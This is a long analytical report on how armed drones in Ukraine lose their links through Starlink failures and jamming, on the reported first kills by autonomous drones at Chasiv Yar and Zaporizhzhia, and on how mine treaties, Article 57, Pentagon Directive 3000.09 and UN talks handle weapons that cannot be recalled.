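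Ukrainian manufacturers and units have tried other precautions. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, told The War Zone that its ground-launched drones were unaffected because their Starlink terminals don't move. It was reconsidering an air-launched version, whose terminal would move fast. In December, Ptashka Drones unveiled an attack drone with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour. That is below the official limit but may still be too fast, because one Ukrainian corps had reported dropouts at 110–120 kilometres an hour.

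TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukrainian forces used satellite links from HiSKY, an Israeli company, to attack a bridge between Russia and Crimea in November. The links also work inside Russia, but they need specialist operators, so Ukraine will probably save them for important missions. The European Union does not expect to have its own network, IRIS², until 2029.

| Precaution | If the whole Starlink network fails | If somebody limits speed | Main drawback |
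|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from Starlink to Starshield | Probably fails too | Fails above the limit, as in October | Same satellites, same company |
| Keep the terminal on the ground and fly by radio | Local crew can still fly; distant staff lose the video | Works | Short range, easier to jam |
| Build slower drones | Fails | Works if the limit stays where it is | Easier to shoot down |
| Add another company's satellites | Works | Works | Cost, training and another owner who can cut the link |

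A second link helps little if it fails for the same reasons as the first. If two independent links are each down 1% of the time, a drone that can use either has no connection 0.01% of the time. If both depend on the same satellites or the same company's decision, the figure may stay close to 1%. Some manufacturers instead build drones that can finish an attack without any link, which creates other problems.

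Crews also need to practise switching to a backup. Chornovol's unit found its alternative only after it had lost contact with two positions. Turning off a unit's terminals for an hour on a quiet night would show which tasks stop, who has the right radio and whether they remember how to use it.

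## Attack drones sent without a link: Ukraine, 2026

In 2026 both armies in Ukraine were testing attack drones that pick their own targets and receive no orders after launch, so the drones have no link to lose. Such drones may have killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, and Ukrainian investigators say that one killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Nobody could have recalled these drones, so their commanders had to set any limits on what they could do before take-off.

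### Why both sides want to do without the link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's nose. *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, an article on the Hungarian science site Qubit, describes pilots whose picture turned to static a few hundred metres before the target. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 12 seconds, so a pilot can lose the attack in the final seconds of a ten-minute flight.

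The published figures on jamming are getting old. Qubit puts Ukrainian FPV hit rates at 40–60% in favourable conditions in 2023, and below 20–30% in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. That comparison overstates the fall, because it sets favourable conditions in 2023 against heavy jamming in 2024. Qubit also cites an estimate by RUSI, a London defence think tank, that Ukraine loses about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming. That estimate appears to date from 2023 and is probably far too low for 2026. Ukraine produced nearly three million FPV drones in 2025, or about 250,000 a month, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

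Removing the link doesn't protect a long-range drone from jamming if it still depends on GPS. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relays a figure, apparently from late 2024, for Russia's Shahed-type drones. At the time, most of these flew to stored coordinates without a pilot, so the jammers were mainly attacking their satellite navigation. Being shot down can be a bigger risk than jamming. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's finding that only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended targets. Defenders shoot down most of the others.

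The link also endangers the pilot, because the enemy can trace the pilot's transmissions. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week to Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts them. Russia has had another reason to look for alternatives since it lost Starlink in February 2026, as the Institute for the Study of War describes in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

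### The cable as an alternative

An optical fibre connects the pilot to the drone without a radio signal that the enemy could jam. Russia began using fibre-controlled drones in the spring of 2024, according to Qubit. The commander can still break off the attack, and the pilot sees the target until impact. But the drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and the fibre leads back to the pilot. Ukrainian units have followed fibres to Russian drone bases and destroyed the bases with rockets.

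Price has become a bigger problem. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. If the rest of the drone costs the same, a fibre version now costs about $2,850, roughly eight times as much as a radio version. Even if fibre drones never missed, they would cost more per hit than radio drones with a 20% hit rate, which cost $1,750 per hit.

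The comparison makes fibre look slightly worse than it is, since shorter spools cost less and a cheap radio drone may not reach 50 kilometres. But it helps explain why an army might prefer a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Both sides also buy most of their fibre from China, often from the same suppliers, so neither can count on a steady supply.

### Who picks the target

An onboard computer can take over navigation from the pilot by using stored images of the ground. It can also fly the final approach after the pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen. In that case a person has chosen the target, usually seconds earlier, but if a tree hides the vehicle, the software may lose it and start tracking a different one.

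When the machine selects the target, a person chooses an area and a list of target types, and the computer decides which object to attack. No person has checked whether that object is a tank or a tractor, or who is standing beside it.

Both armies use the first kind of guidance widely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, states that machine vision had worked at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The Cipher Brief likewise calls full autonomy rare. One partial exception is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. Its task is easier than attacking ground targets because Russian attack drones carry no civilians.

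### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The Oxford Internet Institute records that New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* on 10 June 2026. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in Britain.

Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives the fullest summary. About two years earlier, a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tyson's *Ukraine used ten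 AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

The unit then sent piloted drones to see what had happened. They found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. No recording shows the attacks, and Kokhanovskyy had not overseen the test, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. The unit inferred that its drones had killed the men because the bodies looked like those of other soldiers killed by drones, according to *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian news report. But the bodies could have looked the same after an attack by an ordinary piloted drone, and there were many of those near Chasiv Yar.

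*Potrjeno* also says that the drones carried no video cameras. That can hardly be right if they found their targets by sight, so they probably had cameras but neither sent nor saved the video. The reported finds would account for perhaps three of the ten drones. The rest may have hit the same targets, missed, or attacked something the inspection didn't find. The last possibility matters most for judging the method's safety.

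Kokhanovskyy had supplied technology for the test, though the drones were not his company's, so he knew something about it but also had a product to promote. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the claim as unconfirmed. The technology is well capable of a test of this kind. The claim that it killed anyone rests on an inference by an unnamed unit, relayed by Kokhanovskyy, who was not there.

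Kokhanovskyy said the army had not adopted the method more widely because the defence ministry bars AI from making the final decision to attack. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reports. The ministry may exempt tests from its ban or already have loosened it. Kokhanovskyy said officials and manufacturers were discussing loosening the ban.

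### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, in large numbers against Zaporizhzhia. According to DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026), he added that drone detectors no longer helped. This is presumably because many detectors work by picking up radio signals.

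Three days later a drone exploded at a petrol station in the city. That evening the regional administration reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью*. Later reports put the death toll at three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

The New York Times investigation appeared in August. By Meduza's account, Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They reported finding cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas that would let an operator control the drones. The fatal drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The data on its computer were unencrypted, so the specialists could view the terrain images it used for navigation and read code that showed which kinds of object it would attack.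 They concluded that a person had sent it to the petrol station, where it picked its own final target, probably the propane tanks.

The drone missed them. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded nearby.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The article did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, and the findings about its software come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in publicising them. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates or trails a fibre doesn't need an antenna either. The recognition code is better evidence,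 but it shows only what the drone could do, so what it was aiming at on 6 July remains an inference.

### How autonomous was it?

TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* contradicts itself on the Molniya, first reporting that the drone chose its own final target and later that it locked on only after a human operator had picked the target. Both descriptions are defensible because they use "target" differently. A person picked the petrol station, and the computer apparently picked the tanks there. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one station are a target group selected by an operator, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms.

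According to the Ukrainian account, people chose to attack the petrol station before launch, so the label makes little difference to who made that decision. With better software, the attack would have hit the propane tanks and might well have killed more people.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, The Insider reports. She has also said that autonomous drone technology still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily. These views are compatible, because a system that works well enough to kill people at a petrol station may still be too unreliable to replace pilots along a whole front.

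Drones have become autonomous more slowly than forecast. In September 2024 Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's drone forces, predicted that within six to eight months its drones would need no human pilots. TechRadar points out that they still needed them two years later. Glavcom cites the British researcher Anthony King, who considers human control ethically preferable and, at this stage of the war, more effective.

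### What the commander gives up

A drone without a link gives defenders no radio signal to jam and no command channel to hijack. They can still deceive the drone's camera with decoys, smoke or paint. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have started covering gas tanks with slanted plastic sheets so that the drones' software won't recognise the tanks' shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report.

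A commander who sends an attack drone without a link can't call off the attack, even when the laws of war require it. Heavy jamming would also block a recall order sent over a link, but if a pilot is steering the drone by hand, the same jamming usually stops the attack too.

Let c be the chance that something happens during the flight that ought to stop the attack, such as an ambulance arriving. Let n be the chance that the pilot notices and breaks off. If both kinds of drone recognise targets perfectly, a piloted drone makes c(1 − n)/(1 − c) attacks that somebody should have stopped for each proper hit, and a drone without a link makes c/(1 − c). Jamming losses cancel out because they reduce proper and improper attacks by the same proportion.

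If the chance of such an event is 1% per minute, the chance of at least one during a ten-minute flight, c, is about 9.6%. If the pilot notices half of these events, a piloted drone makes about 5 wrongful attacks per 100 proper hits, and a drone without a link makes about 11. If the drone without a link starts closer and flies for only three minutes, it makes about 3. A short flight can therefore partly replace a pilot's judgement, provided that somebody has looked at the area just before launch.

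The value of n depends on the pilot's intentions as well as eyesight. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner argues in the same Slovenian report that a human pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment, and he doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. But the Institute for the Study of War notes that Russian pilots with live video hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call it a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that these attacks amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

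### Limits on area, time and target type

Without recall, the commander can still restrict where the drone may attack, for how long and what.

An area limit works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. If its navigation may be off by 200 metres and the permitted area is a square one kilometre on each side, planners have to move each edge inwards by 200 metres to be safe, which leaves 36% of the area. If the drone navigates by stored images, snow or bomb damage can increase the error. Planners also need to know that no civilians or friendly soldiers are in the area or will enter it before the drones have finished, and few places near a front line stay clear for long.

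A time limit is the easiest condition for a drone to check, because it needs only a clock that the enemy can't reset by radio. When the time runs out, the drone has to come down somewhere, as it does at the end of a lost-link procedure, and it may not explode. An unexploded drone is dangerous to whoever finds it, and several Molniyas failed to detonate in Zaporizhzhia.

Limits on target type work best for things that only armed forces own, such as artillery or radar vehicles. They work badly for people, because a camera can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighter from someone trying to surrender. Even the two sides' tanks are hard to tell apart in this war, because both armies use many of the same Soviet designs.

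When targets are rare, a large share of the software's reports can be false, as with an alarm that looks for rare compromised robots. Suppose an area holds two tanks and 200 other vehicles, and the software recognises 95% of tanks but mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On average it will report 1.9 real tanks and 2 false ones. Requiring more certainty might reduce the false reports to 0.2 and the real ones to 1.6. The commander would then need more drones to attack as many tanks, but far fewer drones would attack other vehicles, such as tractors.

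| What goes wrong after launch | Area limit | Time limit | Target-type limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians drive into the area | No help | Makes it less likely | Helps if they are not near a permitted target |
| A friendly tank moves in | No help | Makes it less likely | No help if the enemy uses the same model |
| Enemy soldiers surrender | No help | Makes it less likely | Helps only if people are off the list |
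| The drone loses its way | Helps if it detects the error | Limits how far it strays | Leaves fewer things to attack |
| The software mistakes a tractor for a tank | Helps if planners left out farmland | Little help | No help |
| The drone aims correctly but hits something else | No help | No help | No help |

The last row is roughly what Ukrainian investigators describe in Zaporizhzhia. The drone reached the intended petrol station and was probably searching for the intended kind of object, but it hit a building. The safety of a target list also depends on the people who write it, and if the investigators are right, Russian planners put propane tanks on theirs.

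The commander also has to decide what a drone does if it finds nothing on the list. A drone set to accept weaker matches as its battery runs down will probably end up attacking whatever looks most like a target, while one that ends its mission without attacking wastes a few hundred dollars.

Sending ten drones at once adds a risk that none of these limits addresses. All ten run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, and with no video the commander won't know until somebody inspects the area. It would be safer to send one or two, check the results with a piloted drone and then decide whether to send the rest, although the delay gives the enemy time to move.

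### Keeping a receiver

In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad calls for clear limits on where and when weapons that keep learning can operate. She also wants continuous monitoring and reliable ways to intervene or switch the weapons off. A commander could set limits on where and when a drone without a link operates, but monitoring and intervention need some kind of connection.

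A partial solution would be a drone that transmits nothing and carries a small receiver for a single coded order to abort. The enemy couldn't find the drone by its signals, and the ground station would transmit only in an emergency. Jamming could block the order, but the commander would then be no worse off than without the receiver. The code would need good protection, since an enemy who extracted it from a dud could abort every other drone that used it.

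The designer could also reverse the signal, so that the drone attacks only if it receives permission. Jamming would then prevent the attack instead of the recall. This is much safer for anyone on the ground, but it makes the drone vulnerable to jamming again, which is the problem both armies were trying to solve.

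## Rules set in advance for lost control: from the 1907 mine treaty to the Pentagon's directive

Commanders set the limits for each flight when they send drones without a link. Governments have also written general rules for weapons that nobody can call back, starting with sea mines more than a century ago.

### One hour: the Hague rule of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many drifted away and kept sinking ships after the war ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them in fishing boats and small coastal vessels.

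The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

The one-hour rule works even if nobody notices that control has been lost or knows why. The mine disarms itself whether the minelayer has sailed away or sunk, and it needs no signal that the enemy could jam. An expiry time on an attack drone works the same way.

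The one-hour limit was a compromise. Britain had wanted to ban unanchored mines, while other navies wanted to drop them in the path of pursuing ships. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts less than four kilometres in an hour, so a captain could estimate which waters would be dangerous. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour would cover the same distance in about two and a half minutes. A modern rule should therefore set the time limit according to how far the weapon can travel. It must also define "harmless", because a mine can flood and sink, but a drone that switches itself off over a town can still damage buildings when it falls.

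The convention had large gaps. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". It also applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Russia never did, so strictly speaking it bound nobody in the First World War. A less famous provision, which would be useful for drones, requires a navy to warn shipping as soon as military needs allow if the mines it laid are no longer under surveillance. A commander who has lost control of an armed drone could likewise warn air traffic controllers, even without knowing what had gone wrong.

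Later mine rules also account for failures of the disarming mechanism. Under a 1996 protocol, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% do fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those. A similar standard for drones would be more demanding than just requiring a self-destruct device, because the manufacturer would have to test how often the device works.

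### Cancelling an attack that nobody can reach

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main rules on protecting civilians during an attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

Some of the duties apply before the attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

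Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack, even after it has begun, if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must do the same if the civilian harm is likely to be excessive.

When no order can reach the weapon, the simplest answer is that nobody is required to cancel the attack, because nobody can. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. Lawyers usually treat artillery the same way. A gunner who sees a bus approaching the target after firing hasn't broken the duty, because the shell can't be recalled.

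Taken alone, though, this reading favours a commander who gives up control, because someone who sends a drone without a link would have fewer duties during the flight than someone who keeps the link open. The duties that apply before launch partly prevent this. A commander who could have used a weapon with a working recall has to consider that option when choosing the means of attack, and has to think about what might change before the weapon arrives.

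The longer a weapon flies before it strikes, the more likely it is that something will happen that ought to stop the attack. At the rate of 1% per minute used earlier, this happens during about 0.7% of 40-second shell flights, 9.6% of ten-minute flights, and about 45% of flights in which a drone circles for an hour before attacking. The comparison with artillery is therefore reasonable for the shortest flights but very weak for a drone that searches for an hour.

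Enemy jamming may leave a commander with no weapon that has a reliable link. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so Article 57 doesn't ban drones without a link outright. But it requires the commander to consider whether a shorter flight, a smaller area or a later attack would reduce the danger. If even the best available plan would probably cause excessive civilian harm, the commander must abandon the attack.

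A link can also fail unexpectedly during an attack. Suppose a second drone shows an ambulance stopping beside the target, and the attack drone doesn't acknowledge the order to break off. In its study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. The operator should therefore keep sending the order and try any other transmitter within range. If an interceptor is close enough, shooting down the attack drone would also cancel the attack. The Air Force chose to shoot down its Reaper in 2009, but here the law might require it, provided the shot wasn't likely to hurt more people than it saved.

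The meaning of "becomes apparent" is less clear when only the machine has detected the ambulance. The drafters in 1977 had people in mind. If a machine's recognition doesn't count, a drone could identify a protected vehicle and attack it without anybody breaching the duty to cancel. The commander can avoid the question by programming the drone to break off when it recognises a protected vehicle. Article 57 clearly covers this, because it is a precaution taken before launch.

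### The Pentagon's rule of 2012

Article 57 applies to attacks in general, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, dealt specifically with lost communications. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

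If jamming cut the link after a pilot had marked a target, such as a tank, the rule allowed the drone to finish attacking that target but not to look for another one.

The clause was only a condition for the normal approval process. A weapon that didn't meet it could still go to three senior officials, who had to approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces received it. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense could waive that review, except for its legal part.

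### Does the 2012 clause survive in the 2023 text?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, contains no equivalent sentence. It mentions failing communications only in its list of causes of "failure".

Part of the old rule's effect remains, however. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that a pilot steers until the link fails, and that then searches for its own targets, has such a mode, so the three senior officials would have to approve it under either text. The drafters may have dropped the 2012 clause because they thought it redundant.

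The 2012 and 2023 texts differ in how they treat mistakes. Suppose a drone loses its link while following a marked truck, the truck passes behind trees, and the software starts following a tractor. The 2012 clause covered this case by requiring designers to prevent the weapon from choosing a new target after it lost communications. Under the 2023 text, the case falls under the general duty to minimise failures, because nobody intended the drone to work as an autonomous weapon. The directive defines that duty as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective. This standard is looser and leaves more to the people who decide what is acceptable.

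The closest thing to a lost-link rule in the 2023 text is a requirement that a weapon complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Of these limits, the 2012 version mentioned only time.

If the weapon can't finish the attack within the commander's limits and its link is dead, it can't ask for input, so it has to end the attack. Losing the link doesn't trigger this rule by itself. If a commander gives a drone 15 minutes in a certain area and the link fails after five, the drone can continue for another ten minutes as long as it stays within its limits. A commander who wants it to stop earlier could make a working link one of the constraints. The directive doesn't require this or set any limits in minutes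 or kilometres.

The rule also works only if the weapon detects that it has left its limits, and spoofing can prevent that. The directive deals with this separately by requiring tests against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications | Must not select and attack new targets | No specific rule; senior review if the weapon is meant to have an autonomous mode |
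| Weapon can't finish within its limits | Time limit: end the attack or ask the operator | Time, area and other limits: end the attack or ask the operator |
| Outsiders | Guard against "loss of control" to unauthorised parties | Guard against unauthorised parties "interfering" |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | Needs senior review | No senior review if it attacks only objects, not people |
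| Waiver of the senior review in urgent cases | Does not cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate duty to review legality remains |

### Tamper protection, deactivation and the weapons left out

The 2023 directive requires tamper protection and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that interference could cause. Its term "interfering" is broader than the "loss of control" in the 2012 text. For example, an enemy who feeds a drone false positions is interfering with it without necessarily taking control. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs senior approval, they must also show that they can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This would help a commander whose drones had started missing targets because the enemy had studied a captured one.

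The Pentagon's directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. It also includes the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't explain how operators could do that without a communications link.

The Pentagon's directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has failed. Failure includes degraded communications, so a weapon that nobody can stop once its radio is jammed hardly meets the definition. On this reading, a gun with its operator beside it could qualify, while the same gun on an uncrewed boat might need a second link or an automatic shut-off. Meeting the definition matters because supervised weapons that defend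 bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack can avoid the senior review.

The directive leaves out much of the equipment that commanders lose. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't have covered the RQ-170 in Iran or the Shadow that flew to Colorado. Other rules govern how to protect the secrets on an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The directive also excludes mines and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided ones. That last exclusion probably covers most attack drones controlled over optical fibre.

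The rules also leave unclear what counts as a target that a person has selected. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank isn't specific enough. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation it saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The brigade could ask a person to choose again if it had a working link to the drones, but otherwise the drones would be selecting from whatever tanks they found there.

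### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December there appeared to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued a new version, so outsiders cannot tell whether any new version contains a rule on lost communications.

The Pentagon may have finished a new directive without announcing it. According to NDTV, it approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it and did not release the document, even though it is unclassified. The 2023 directive remains the latest public version.

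The number of weapons the directive covers is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

Supporters of a revision argue that the technology has advanced. The April doctrine says that the speed of future wars and progress by America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy on AI could be outdated within six months, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Just Security calls for a narrower update to clarify the definitions. It points out that future weapons may be parts of a larger network, so the autonomy might not be in any single weapon. In such a network,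 a drone that has lost contact with its operator may still receive targets from other machines.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) fears that the update will weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, he objected to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to the short deadline. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied soldiers and civilians in countries that host US forces.

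He also warned that an enemy might cause such an incident on purpose. If an adversary manipulated an American weapon into killing residents near an American base, the host government might close the base or bar American aircraft from its airspace. The threshold for excluding a suspect robot depends on L, the loss from keeping a compromised one, and these consequences would make L much larger than the damage from one explosion. A commander in an allied country would therefore have reason to ground a suspect weapon on much weaker evidence.

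Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He didn't ask what a weapon should do when it loses its link. He requested answers by 26 June, and about a week after he wrote, NOTUS reported that he hadn't received any.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human had always been in the loop. This seems inconsistent with the directive, which includes a procedure for approving fully autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing how the armed forces use their weapons now rather than what the directive requires.

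Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technology. He was less worried than Gallego about a new version because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable when a failure would endanger the soldiers using the weapon, as when a drone turns on its own unit, but they have less direct reason to notice harm to civilians far from the launch site. Horowitz still thought Congress should write human judgement about the use of force into law.

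The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as it stood in June, would do part of this. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill didn't define those levels. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

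The reporting requirement might be the most useful part for commanders. The probability that a drone that has stopped communicating is compromised depends on how often each kind of failure happens, and the public record on autonomous weapons contains too little data to estimate it. Even classified reports would help the people who write lost-link procedures, if Congress or the Pentagon shared the findings with them.

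### What the UN draft requires

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols include the 1996 mine rules. An expert group worked on a possible new agreement from 2024 to 2026. In March 2026 it discussed a draft in Geneva (Varella, 2026), the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025).

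The draft includes measures to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. It would also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission unless a person is involved. The key measure for lost control would ensure that somebody can switch the weapon off in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

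The mine protocol uses similar terms. A self-destruct mechanism blows up the weapon, while a self-neutralising one makes it inoperable without necessarily destroying it. A weapon self-deactivates when a part it needs, usually its battery, runs out for good.

The words "and/or" weaken the item considerably. A state could satisfy it with a weapon that an operator can switch off by radio but that has no automatic mechanism, so jamming would leave no way to stop it. A state could also choose a timer and no means of recall. Requiring both would have protected people on the ground much better, since the timer would still work when the radio link failed. But it would have made every weapon more expensive and added a second device that could go off by mistake.

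The expert group adopted its final report on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report keeps the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but no longer refers to design and development or to the predictability and reliability of weapons.

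Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, doesn't list deactivation among the items removed, but that is weak evidence that it was kept. The removal of "design and development" matters either way, because a commander can't add a self-destruct mechanism to a drone already in the air. A rule that covers only the use of weapons therefore applies too late to help, unless it forbids using weapons that lack the mechanism.

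### The November 2026 review conference

Treaty supporters hoped that a review conference in November would start formal negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed this, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

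Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at around two in the morning on the last night, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the other reports agree on the outcome.

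The experts now have two more years to develop an instrument, and they may recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating such a treaty immediately.

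Some observers told Reuters that states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. A group of willing states could agree on strict rules for deactivation much faster, but the countries that make the most drones would probably stay out. Such a group could avoid a mistake of the 1907 convention by making its rules bind each member in every war, whether or not the enemy has joined.

Commanders therefore have no international rule for what an armed drone must do when it loses its link. The duties in Article 57 apply, and some armed forces have their own policies, but someone still has to turn these into instructions for a particular weapon and mission.

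### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes a form for such instructions, the advance control directive. A commander uses it to authorise a weapon's actions in advance, after taking time to think about them. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive specifying which treatments doctors should give or withhold if the patient can no longer decide. She intends it for operations too fast for a person to follow, and for very slow ones during which nobody could stay alert. It would also suit a lost link, because the commander can't take part in the decision then either.

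Advance directives in medicine are generally valid only under certain conditions, each with a rough military counterpart. The patient must be competent to decide, so the commander needs the authority to order the attack and enough training to understand the weapon. The patient needs adequate information, which for a weapon includes its error rates and how it behaves when jammed. The patient must decide freely, and a commander who signs a standard form in ten seconds because the mission is late hasn't really made a decision. Finally, the directive must cover the situation that arises. A patient can also withdraw a directive while still able to decide, as a commander can change a drone's orders while the link works.

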